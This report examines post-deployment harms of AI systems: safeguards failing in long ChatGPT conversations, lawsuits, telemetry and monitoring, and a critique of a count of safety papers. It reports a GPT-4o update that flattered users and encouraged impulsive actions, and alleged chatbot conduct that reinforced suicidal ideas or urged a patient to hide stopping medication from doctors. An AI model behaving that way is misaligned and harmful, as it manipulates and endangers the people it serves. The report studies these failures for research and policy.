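# Research on the harms of AI systems after release, and proposals to open their usage records to outside study

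## What are post-deployment risks, and what do running AI systems record?

Companies test AI models before release, usually by giving them prepared tasks or trying to provoke failures, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Deployment is the period after release, when people use the system. A post-deployment risk is a risk of harm that arises, or can be observed, only during that period. Much of the evidence about such harms consists of records of what people typed and what the system did in response, and the companies that run the systems hold most of these records.

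In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A tester who types one worrying sentence into a new conversation and sees the crisis line would miss this failure.

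Several lawsuits allege harm after prolonged use of this kind. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hiking routes, before three months of philosophical conversations that they allege reinforced harmful ideas about life and death. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two more plaintiffs allege that several months of using the chatbot left them with psychosis. These claims are unproven. In the earlier case of Adam Raine, aged 16, OpenAI denied responsibility and pointed to misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Complaints like these can't establish what caused the harm or how common it is. OpenAI's remark about long conversations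 is better evidence, at least that the weakness exists, because making it was against the company's interest.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the system still fails. The test conversations also imitated dangerous situations instead of sampling real ones.

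### Models, systems and the companies behind them

People use an AI system, which consists of a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, tools, filters, memory and interface. A long conversation adds to the text, and sometimes to the stored memory, that the software sends to the model with each new message, but it does not retrain the model.

A developer builds a model, and a deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, but developers also sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets other firms send requests to the model and build their own products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and many of the guardrails in a developer's own app may be missing when another firm uses the same model through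 the API, which leaves that firm responsible for safety. They found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, such firms install guardrails. A good safety result for ChatGPT is therefore only weak evidence that a homework app running on the same model is safe.

### What brings the risks out

Scale is the simplest reason that risks appear after release. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an OpenAI figure reported in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If one health answer in a million were dangerous, a test of 10,000 questions would have about a 99% chance of producing no dangerous answers, but 300 million people asking one question each per week would receive about 300 of them every week.

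The harm from repeated use may not be present in any single exchange. OpenAI describes a case in which one conversation contains faint signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks innocent unless someone connects the two. Duration also matters for models that work alone on long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited, monitored internal use of such a model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

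Risk also depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. International Business Times UK reports that the allegations are contested and that OpenAI says she used a model it has since discontinued. Whatever the court decides, general information about how doctors withdraw a drug carries little risk for a pharmacy student but a lot for a patient who acts on it alone.

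Harm can also come from the combination of a model with other software. For example, an airline's booking assistant might run on another company's model. A customer tells the assistant that her mother is ill and asks it to cancel her flight if she can get her money back. The software searches the airline's documents and gives the model a fourteen-month-old page of fare rules. The model reports that the page promises a full refund and uses the cancellation tool. But the airline has since tightened its rules, so the customer loses her fare, even though the search found a relevant page, the model reported it accurately and the tool cancelled the right booking. Such failures are hard to anticipate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, tool integrations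 and interactions with downstream systems, and they judge the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature.

Commercial tuning means adjusting a product towards what users like or what keeps them using it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards higher-scoring ones. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main score that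 had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The prepared evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. The A/B test missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was close to what the new training score rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the favorable results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By then the model was in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

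### One request, field by field

Telemetry consists of the logs, usage metrics and traces that a running system records about its own operation and use. A trace links the records of one request's path through the system. The airline assistant's trace for the cancelled flight might look like this, with the developer and the airline each holding part of it.

| Field | Entry in the invented trace | Who holds it |
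|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:14:07, with a request number | Both companies |
| Model version | The model's name and the date of its build | The airline knows the name it asked for; the developer knows which build answered |
| System prompt | Standing instructions: help with bookings, never promise compensation | The airline wrote it; the developer receives it with the request |
| User's message | The question about cancelling | Both |
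| Retrieved text | The old page of fare rules | The airline holds the page, its date and the newer version; the developer receives only the pasted words |
| Tool call | Cancel the booking; result: done | The developer receives the model's call and any result the airline sends back; only the airline holds the booking |
| Filter decision | Developer's filter: no violation. Airline's filter: no abusive language | Each company holds the decision of its own filter |
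| Output | A confirmation that promises a full refund | Both, though the airline can alter the text before display |
| User reaction | Thumbs-up after nine seconds | The airline, unless it passes the rating on |

If the airline had built its own model, one company would hold every row. Because the airline uses the model through an API, the developer cannot see that the fare page was out of date, and the airline may not know whether the developer changed the build last week. Even when the developer receives a request, contracts and privacy promises may limit how long it stores the text and who may read it. If the airline runs an open-weight model (one whose trained network anyone can download) on its own machines, the developer may receive nothing. According to earlier research quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from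 the US standards body NIST, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer shares what it learns from monitoring that use or from its own customers.

A trace usually explains little on its own. For example, it might record the system prompt only as "version 41", and an investigator would then have to find the text of that version. Stored objects that shaped what the system did, such as model versions, system prompts, fine-tuning datasets and filter settings, are called artifacts. An investigator with both the trace and the artifacts could try to rerun the request, although the same input can produce a different output.

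Some facts are missing from the trace. Its last entry is a thumbs-up, and a developer that trained on that rating would be treating the exchange as a success. The refusal of the refund two weeks later is recorded, if anywhere, in the airline's complaints files. The trace does not show whether the customer would have cancelled anyway, or whether she understood that the cancellation was final. It may not show her age or state of health either. People at NIST's workshops wanted to know whether children, doctors or care homes were using a system, because the stakes depend on who is using it. The trace cannot establish intentions either. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations in aggregate without staff reading them, who concede that it cannot definitively determine why a user made a request or show the full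 effects on society.

The lost fare is an incident, an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. Whether anyone outside the airline hears of it depends largely on luck. One workshop participant complained that current incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. When thousands of travellers each lose a small amount, individual travellers may never recognise their loss as an incident.

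### Six kinds of monitoring

Post-deployment monitoring covers any measurement of a system after release, continuous or occasional; EU law calls its version post-market monitoring. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories, which the airline assistant can illustrate:

- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended. The airline could compare a sample of answers with the current fare rules.
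- Operational monitoring measures whether the infrastructure gives consistent service, such as response times and outages. Nothing would have looked wrong here on the night of the cancelled flight.
- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of the output. Do customers realise that the assistant can cancel a booking for good?
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse, for instance a way to cancel a stranger's flight.
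- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines, here perhaps the rules on refunds.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide downstream effects, and whether the system promotes what the report calls human flourishing.

Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first drafted one set of categories themselves from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models, told them that "approximately 6 categories should be sufficient", and then worked from both drafts. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium, who proposed their own categories before they saw the staff's. (Those figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements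 by theme and revised the categories, while the literature review grew to 87 papers through participants' suggestions and the papers' references.

Given that prompt, the number of categories, six, means little. They are a reasonable way to organise the catalogue of difficulties, which Rao and colleagues present as the report's main contribution. Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what the papers covered, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that this could signal a relatively underexplored area, which bears on research priorities. The evidence is weak because the organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops and gathered the papers partly by following citations, but it is in line with a stronger claim from outside government.

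### The two claims in dispute

Strauss and colleagues, most of them at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council, analyzed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six US universities. They argue that research, especially corporate research, concentrates on the model before release and neglects what happens to users and society afterwards. They acknowledge in a footnote that the companies also revise their models in response to user feedback. A count of papers misses whatever the companies learn this way but don't publish.

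They also argue that, as a remedy, outside researchers and auditors need structured access to telemetry and artifacts. This means controlled access for approved people, with rules on who may ask what, by which technical route and under which safeguards. A tiered version would give researchers, auditors and regulators different depths of data. The authors think this is increasingly feasible because commercial monitoring tools already collect traces in fairly standard forms. They also expect that companies would need a safe harbour, a legal promise that good-faith disclosure will not be punished, since the records could expose them to liability.

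How much such access would reveal depends on the question. With the airline's traces and document store, a researcher could probably find every customer who received the old fare rules. The researcher would also need the airline's refund records to count how many of those customers lost money, and the model's developer has never held those records.

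## How neglected is research on harms after release?

The claim that research neglects deployed AI systems rests largely on one count of papers, which Strauss and colleagues released as a working paper in April 2025. They reported that only 4% of papers from five large AI companies deal with areas where deployed AI carries high risks, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Some neglect is probably real, but the 4% figure is a poor measure of it because of how the researchers counted.

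### How the count works

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, for work from January 2020 to March 2025 by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". Because OpenAlex's coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic is patchy, they added publication lists from the two companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

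Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers split the credit, a method called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's ten authors work at Microsoft, Microsoft receives 0.2 of a paper. This method credits the universities with 3,578 papers and the companies with 1,527, and the remaining credit goes to co-authors elsewhere. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the company papers, OpenAI for 64 and Anthropic for 62, so any average for "companies" mostly describes Google DeepMind.

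The researchers selected safety and reliability papers in two stages. First, software scanned titles and abstracts for 23 words and phrases, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", which removed about half of the papers. A language model then checked whether each remaining paper was actually about safety and reliability, which removed roughly two-thirds of them and left 1,178. After the split of credit, these count as 438 university papers and 255 company papers, 693 in total.

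A language model then gave each of these papers exactly one of eight labels, based on its title and abstract:

- Testing and evaluation covers benchmarks, audits and other measurements of what models can do and where they fail.
- Alignment (pre-deployment) covers ways to make a model act as people intend.
- Post-deployment risks and model traits covers the effects of products on the market, including addictiveness, persuasion, sycophancy and misuse for profit.
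- Ethics and bias covers unfair treatment of groups of people.
- Multi-agent and agentic safety covers AI systems that act on their own or deal with one another.
- Interpretability and transparency covers explanations of how models reach their outputs.
- Policy and governance covers laws, standards and company rules.
- Privacy and security covers attacks, theft and leaks of personal data.

Companies' work on alignment and testing grew quickly over the period, while they published little on post-deployment risks in any year. But several well-cited papers on sycophancy and persuasion were mislabeled under alignment and other headings, although the definitions put both subjects under post-deployment risks. The researchers therefore separately searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight risk areas, and the 4% comes from that search.

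| Risk area | Some of the keywords | University papers | Company papers | Share that counts as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
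| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial | marketing, hiring, advertisements | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright violations, dataset licensing | 3 | 2 | 94% |
| Total in the paper's text | | 217 (6% of 3,578) | 67 (4% of 1,527) | |

The rows add up to 220 and 70, slightly more than the totals in the text. The difference could come from rounding or from a few papers that match two areas.

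The five companies published the equivalent of only six papers on behavioural topics in just over five years. The researchers found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, and only four on moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two of those four concern the review of Google advertisements, one concerns open-source software projects and one concerns toxic content in general, so the search apparently found nothing on the filters around chatbots. Since these filters are a standard part of every large chatbot, this result is surprising and may mean that the search missed some papers.

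### What the 4% is a share of

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's blog post about the study, states that "96% of corporate 'safety' outputs" stop at concerns that come before release, such as alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. The study's paper does not support this claim. The remaining 4% is 67 of the 1,527 papers the companies published on generative AI, and 1,272 of the 1,527 (83%) are not safety papers. The 96% therefore includes, for example, papers on making a model run faster.

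The paper doesn't state what share of safety research deals with harms after release, but its table allows a rough estimate. Of the 62 medical papers, 26% count as safety research, or about 16 papers. The same calculation gives about 23 of the 61 misinformation papers and about 29 of the 52 accuracy papers. The total for all eight areas is about 114, or 16% of the 693 safety papers. If the percentages for each area are the same for companies and universities, the share is about 12% for companies (32 of 255) and 19% for universities (82 of 438).

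The reliability of these estimates depends on a column headed "% Safety", which has no explanation of its basis. The natural reading is that it gives the share of each area's papers that passed the two-stage selection. Papers that match two areas also count twice. Whatever the column means, the 67 papers from companies would make up only 26% of the companies' 255 safety papers even if all of them were safety research. So the corrected figure for companies is several times the 4% but still a minority.

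The table also makes the companies look less unusual than the blog post suggests. Their overall share is lower than the universities', at 4% of papers against 6%, but the difference comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Several of the universities have medical schools, which probably explains part of the difference in medicine. In the other five areas together, the companies have the higher share, at 2.9% against 2.2%, and they write about accuracy at twice the universities' rate.

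### Topics and stages

Keywords identify a paper's topic, but the claim is about the stage at which researchers look for harm. This mismatch is a larger problem than the choice of denominator. The four invented studies below show how large it can be.

| Invented study | Matches a listed keyword? | Uses evidence from deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark that counts hallucinations in answers to prepared questions | Yes | No |
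| An analysis of chat logs for signs that users are becoming isolated | No | Yes |
| A hospital's study of the advice its patients received from a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| A new way to train models to follow instructions | No | No |

The study includes papers of the first kind, which raise the 4% figure. Its appendix lists, among papers on behaviour, a Google DeepMind evaluation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion, which is the sort of test a company runs before release. The keyword "reward-hacking" refers to a model exploiting flaws in the score meant to guide it, which is largely a training problem.

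Other features of the search lower the estimate. A survey of teenagers who talk to "AI companions" would be missing from the 9,439 papers if it never used the words "language model" or "GPT". The paper's list of behavioural keywords includes "addictive" but not "addiction", and has no words for loneliness, dependence or suicide. These omissions may partly explain why it found no papers on addiction or relationships with chatbots. Nobody has worked out whether the errors in each direction roughly cancel out.

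The researchers report one attempt to sort papers by stage in a footnote. They used two language models to search the testing and evaluation papers for work with real-world telemetry, user studies or live monitoring, and found that only around 15% to 35% dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. The method was crude. It relied on word searches in titles and abstracts, both models left many papers unclassified, and one moved most of these to pre-deployment "when pushed". But this definition of post-deployment work is much closer to the subject of the dispute than a list of topics is. The researchers also describe the split as "roughly even" for academic and corporate research. If this means that the two groups had similar shares of post-deployment papers, it is further evidence that companies are not so different from universities in this respect.

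Allowing only one label per paper is also a problem, because some papers fit two categories. A study of racial bias in a hiring tool that employers already use would fit both "ethics and bias" and "post-deployment risks", but the language model could assign only one. The appendix on method doesn't describe any check of the model's labels against human readers' labels, so the error rate is unknown.

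The paper's abstract gives bias as the example of a deployment-stage issue to which companies now pay less attention, but it is doubtful that bias belongs to that stage. The researchers note that people have traditionally traced a model's bias to its training data, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the fine-tuning method, all of which exist before release. Companies could therefore write fewer papers on bias without doing less research on deployed systems. The paper describes the category it reserves for post-deployment risks as a consistently low priority rather than a declining one.

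### What the papers cannot show

The count misses unpublished work, which may have become more common. The study's data show a steep fall in Google DeepMind's output between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers cite a newspaper report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Companies also publish some of their findings in misuse reports, several of which the researchers cite, but a database of articles, book chapters and preprints can easily miss these.

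The study measures influence by citations, and these figures are even less reliable. The high-risk areas receive about 4% of the citations to company papers, the same as their share of the papers. But the data have no citation figure for a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding these would raise OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. This would hardly change the 4%, but it would change how much influence the study attributes to each company.

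The findings also depend on the period covered, which begins almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when there was far less deployment to study, and ends a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The peer-reviewed version that Strauss and colleagues published in *IEEE Access* in 2026 has the same 1,178 papers out of 9,439 and the same final month, so it does not cover the usage studies that companies have published since. Its abstract calls them papers on "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability", a sensible change because so much of the sample is about ordinary failures.

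The choice of institutions also limits the conclusion. The count covers five companies and six US universities, which are an important part of AI research, but it leaves out universities outside the United States, charities, and hospitals with no co-author at the chosen institutions. Doctors, psychologists and consumer groups elsewhere may be most likely to see the harm. A shortage in this sample is therefore good evidence about the priorities of prominent AI laboratories, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

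### Earlier maps of safety research

Strauss and colleagues write that the shift they see in research emphasis broadly confirms two earlier studies. Neither study looked for deployment research, so neither could have found a shortage of it.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They chose the best-fitting category for each paper by reading its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts that people can follow, accounted for 24%. Robustness to unusual inputs made up 13% and safety evaluations 11%. No papers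 were specifically about safety problems that arise when AI systems interact.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately excluded research on systems already in use from these figures, describing it as a separate type of valuable research. Their percentages show which kinds of development research the companies preferred, and they warn that even for that research, unpublished work could be a significant omission.

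The two datasets are not fully independent either. The later study filled gaps in OpenAlex with the list of OpenAI and Anthropic publications that Delaney and colleagues had gathered. If papers on deployed systems had already been filtered out of that list, adding it would make the two companies look more focused on development than they were. Anyone could check whether the list was filtered by using the published code of both projects.

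Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, studied a larger set of 15,197 papers. Their method groups publications that cite one another. They found 42 groups in which at least 5% of the papers contained their keywords and at least half were about AI, then narrowed these to eight by reading samples. But they were looking for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one), and they state that these three technical topics do not cover all of AI safety.

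The search keywords excluded "distributional shift" for a good practical reason: researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. But it is also one of the technical terms most closely connected with deployment. It refers to a system encountering data that differ from the data it learned from, which is a common way for a product to fail after release. The study's data also predate ChatGPT.

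*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) again divided the field by research area and explicitly not by "model lifecycle stages". None of these maps records the lifecycle stage, so we can't tell from them whether the 4% share is higher or lower than in the past.

### Which harms do evaluations cover?

Reviews of evaluations address the question more directly, because they consider what each test examines as well as its subject. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system can produce, the human interaction layer what happens to the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

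They illustrate the layers with dangerous scientific information. At the capability layer, a tester checks whether the model can output harmful biological information. At the human interaction layer, a researcher might measure how likely people are to unknowingly follow instructions for making a dangerous compound when the AI system acts as their laboratory assistant. At the systemic layer, a researcher would model how a new biological hazard could spread. A model could pass the capability check on a narrow set of questions and still cause harm at the human interaction layer.

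Weidinger and colleagues report significant gaps in existing evaluations of the human and social layers, and of systems that produce images, audio or video. They say that evaluation at the human interaction layer always needs human participants, whom researchers sometimes have to follow over time. The layers do not correspond exactly to the stages before and after release, because a company can run an experiment with volunteers before release and an outsider can run a capability benchmark years afterwards.

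Long conversations are clearly under-studied. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier reviews that evaluations with several turns of conversation remain scarce. Most of these assume a user who is trying to make the system misbehave. Hardly any would show what happens to someone with no bad intentions who talks to a chatbot every evening. This is better evidence of neglect than the 4% figure, because it concerns how researchers test rather than the words in their abstracts. But multi-turn testing has become more common at some companies since 2024. For example, OpenAI's 2026 results on suicide and self-harm came from long test conversations.

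According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 211 of 248 post-release sources that reported evaluations of social impact (85%) came entirely from third parties. Another 17 came from the companies that made the models, and 20 came from companies that tested their own models alongside others'.

That is a lot of outside work, and it counts against any suggestion that nobody examines models after release. But "post-release" describes when a source appeared. An outsider who runs a fixed set of questions through a model the week after its launch has learned nothing about how people use it. The study also covers general-purpose models and excludes those fine-tuned for particular uses, which leaves out many of the products in which harm would occur. And since companies report many of their own tests at launch, their small share of later sources is partly to be expected. (Some of the co-authors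 had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, which they disclose.)

The most recent review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), looks at what companies publish about the effects of their models. Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose partners include large AI companies. The report covers more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports concerning 13 model providers. It rates progress between 2025 and 2026 on four practices, separately for the leading providers and for the rest.

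The leaders made significant progress in sharing information about usage. They made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while everyone else made limited progress. Both groups made moderate progress in researching the effects of deployed models on society. These are verbal ratings by two people, so they cannot be compared with a percentage of papers. But they suggest that the picture from March 2025 is out of date in at least one respect, because the public now has more information than ever before about how people use AI.

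The same Partnership on AI report concludes that the prevalence of harms, serious incidents and broader effects on society remains unknown. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but not how common other kinds of misuse are. Some voluntarily disclose security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety concerns. Even a detailed breakdown of how many people use a chatbot for coding, homework or health does not show how often its health answers hurt someone.

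### What a better count would need

A better count would label each paper with every harm it studies and every source of evidence it uses: prepared tests, experiments with volunteers, surveys of users, records of live use, or incidents. The people assigning labels would often need to read the full text, because an abstract may mention "conversations" without making clear whether real users or researchers wrote them.

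People would also have to check the labels. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that AI safety research has no agreed boundary. ETO, which tracks research trends with help from analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had to write its own definition. Staff tested it by marking articles as safety research or not, and revised it over several rounds. Doing the same with the labels "before release" and "after release" would take fairly little work. If two people labeled a random sample of 200 of the 1,178 papers, the result would be more informative than the keyword search, and their disagreements would show how blurred the line between the stages is.

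The count should also include reports that never become academic papers, and it should show each year separately. A single figure for 2020 to 2025 would combine a time when few people had used a chatbot with a time when hundreds of millions used one every week.

Even a perfect count would not settle what share is too low. Research before release can prevent a harm altogether, and some of it is also useful after release, so there is no reason to expect an even split between the two stages. A rising number of papers may not mean wider coverage. Weidinger and colleagues trace how the GPT-3 paper modified a 2019 test for bias in the sentiment of generated text. Google DeepMind then repeated the test with more prompts for its model Gopher, and Google drew on those prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity. Each of these papers would add to a count of research on bias, though they share much of their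 method.

A more useful test might be to list the harms and check whether anyone has published an estimate of how often each one happens in real use. This test supports the claim of neglect fairly well for 2026, at least for what the 13 providers have made public, and it doesn't depend on the 4% figure. But some people may have tried to estimate these rates without publishing a result.

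## Why might research turn away from deployed systems?

Even by the more generous estimates, only a minority of published safety research is about harms after release. At least five factors could explain this. Fear of liability and commercial secrecy would mainly affect companies, while a lack of data and the way universities reward research would mainly affect academics. A belief that catastrophic risks deserve priority could influence both groups.

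### Liability and reputation

Suppose a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers and finds that some of them get worse. If the company publishes the study, a family that sues can use it as evidence that the company knew about the danger, and a regulator can ask what the company did next. Keeping the study private gives only partial protection, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody does the study.

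Strauss and colleagues call the secrecy around usage records "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure", since detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. But the lawsuits they cite concern what products did, such as allegedly encouraging self-harm, not research the companies published. The closest precedent in the AI Disclosures Project's blog post is Facebook's withholding of internal findings on how its algorithms affected users.

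The best evidence that an AI company holds back unwelcome findings concerns jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative results from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Sources cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* said that Tom Cunningham, who left the team, wrote in a farewell message that it faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. The account depends largely on unnamed sources. It is also better evidence of concern for reputation than of a fear of lawsuits, because anyone is unlikely to sue over a forecast of unemployment.

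Copyright offers a rough test of the legal explanation, because Strauss and colleagues cite nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers. If lawsuits were decisive, the companies would avoid the subject and the universities would not. The companies published only two papers on copyright, but the universities published only three, a smaller share of their output. On accuracy, the companies published at twice the universities' rate, although invented facts create legal risks too. The copyright numbers are tiny, but they provide no evidence that lawsuits made the difference.

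### Competition and secrecy

Companies also have reasons to hide research from one another. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, the Financial Times first reported the change in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former research scientists. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of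 AI progress* describes the same tendency among AI companies generally.

Researchers have also moved into product work. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined DeepMind before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products for Google. By July 2026 the company had reassigned most of the people who wrote its best-known paper on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, some of them to projects connected with Gemini, Google's main AI model.

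All this could explain why companies publish fewer papers, but not why so few of those papers concern deployed systems. A general fall in publishing would reduce papers on high-risk areas about as much as other papers, leaving the 4% roughly where it was. The share falls only if companies hold back papers about their products' effects more than other papers. DeepMind's reported embargo on papers that make Gemini look bad would lower the share, but its reported embargo on new techniques would raise it, because papers on new techniques are mostly about building models. A researcher who joins the Gemini team is probably closer to users' complaints than before, even if she no longer writes papers.

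Competition also leaves less time for safety work before release. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly".

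A rushed release can fail even if the company does not want to exploit its users. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the sycophantic GPT-4o update was an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people online. The AI Disclosures Project replies that even if he is right, competition for market share explains why OpenAI released the update so quickly.

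### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST workshops brought together model developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators, so some participants had presumably seen these incentives firsthand. According to Rao and colleagues, participants described a "move fast and break things" mindset among AI companies, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also said that developers and deployers lack requirements or other incentives to worry about harm to people. One pointed out that customers who don't want monitoring have no reason to pay for it as an extra feature.

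Transparency towards the rest of the industry was a low priority. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that some organisations benefit from hiding information that would be useful to society but bad for them. Some of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed also give more innocent reasons. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers privacy.

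Several participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, which rises when AI agents work on long tasks or when people have to check the results. Many organisations also struggle to hire experts who can decide what to measure. Participants said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. A company could therefore monitor its system poorly even if it had nothing to hide.

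The quotations are anonymous and come from notes, and Rao and colleagues do not say how many participants agreed with each one. The quotations are good evidence that practitioners recognise these obstacles, but not of how much each obstacle matters. They are also more about monitoring than about publishing research.

### Missing data and academic rewards

University researchers may turn away from deployed systems because they lack access to user conversations and other company records. Strauss and colleagues list user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning datasets and internal performance measures among the records that only companies hold. Outsiders have to work with incidents reported in the press or limited collections of chat logs. Some academics have formal partnerships with companies, but these typically restrict access and require the company's approval before publication.

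In an exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Their success relied heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without the data failed. The exercise tested auditing and didn't involve real users, but an outsider looking for a pattern in private conversations has a similar problem.

If missing data is the main obstacle, one would expect academics to publish more on subjects where they have other sources, and the count of papers roughly fits this. The universities' lead over the companies comes from medicine, misinformation and finance, where researchers can use hospital records, public posts and market data. On sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour, where much of the evidence is in private chats, the shares are almost equal, at about 0.4% of papers for each group. But the lead in medicine could also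 be due to universities having medical schools, and nobody has checked what data these papers used.

Academic rewards could produce a similar result. A researcher can build a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), run it on every new model and earn a citation whenever others use it. To study patients who follow a chatbot's advice, she needs approval, volunteers and months of follow-up, and the company may have replaced the model by the time she has results. One NIST participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even field studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is easy to find instead of where the answer is likely to be.

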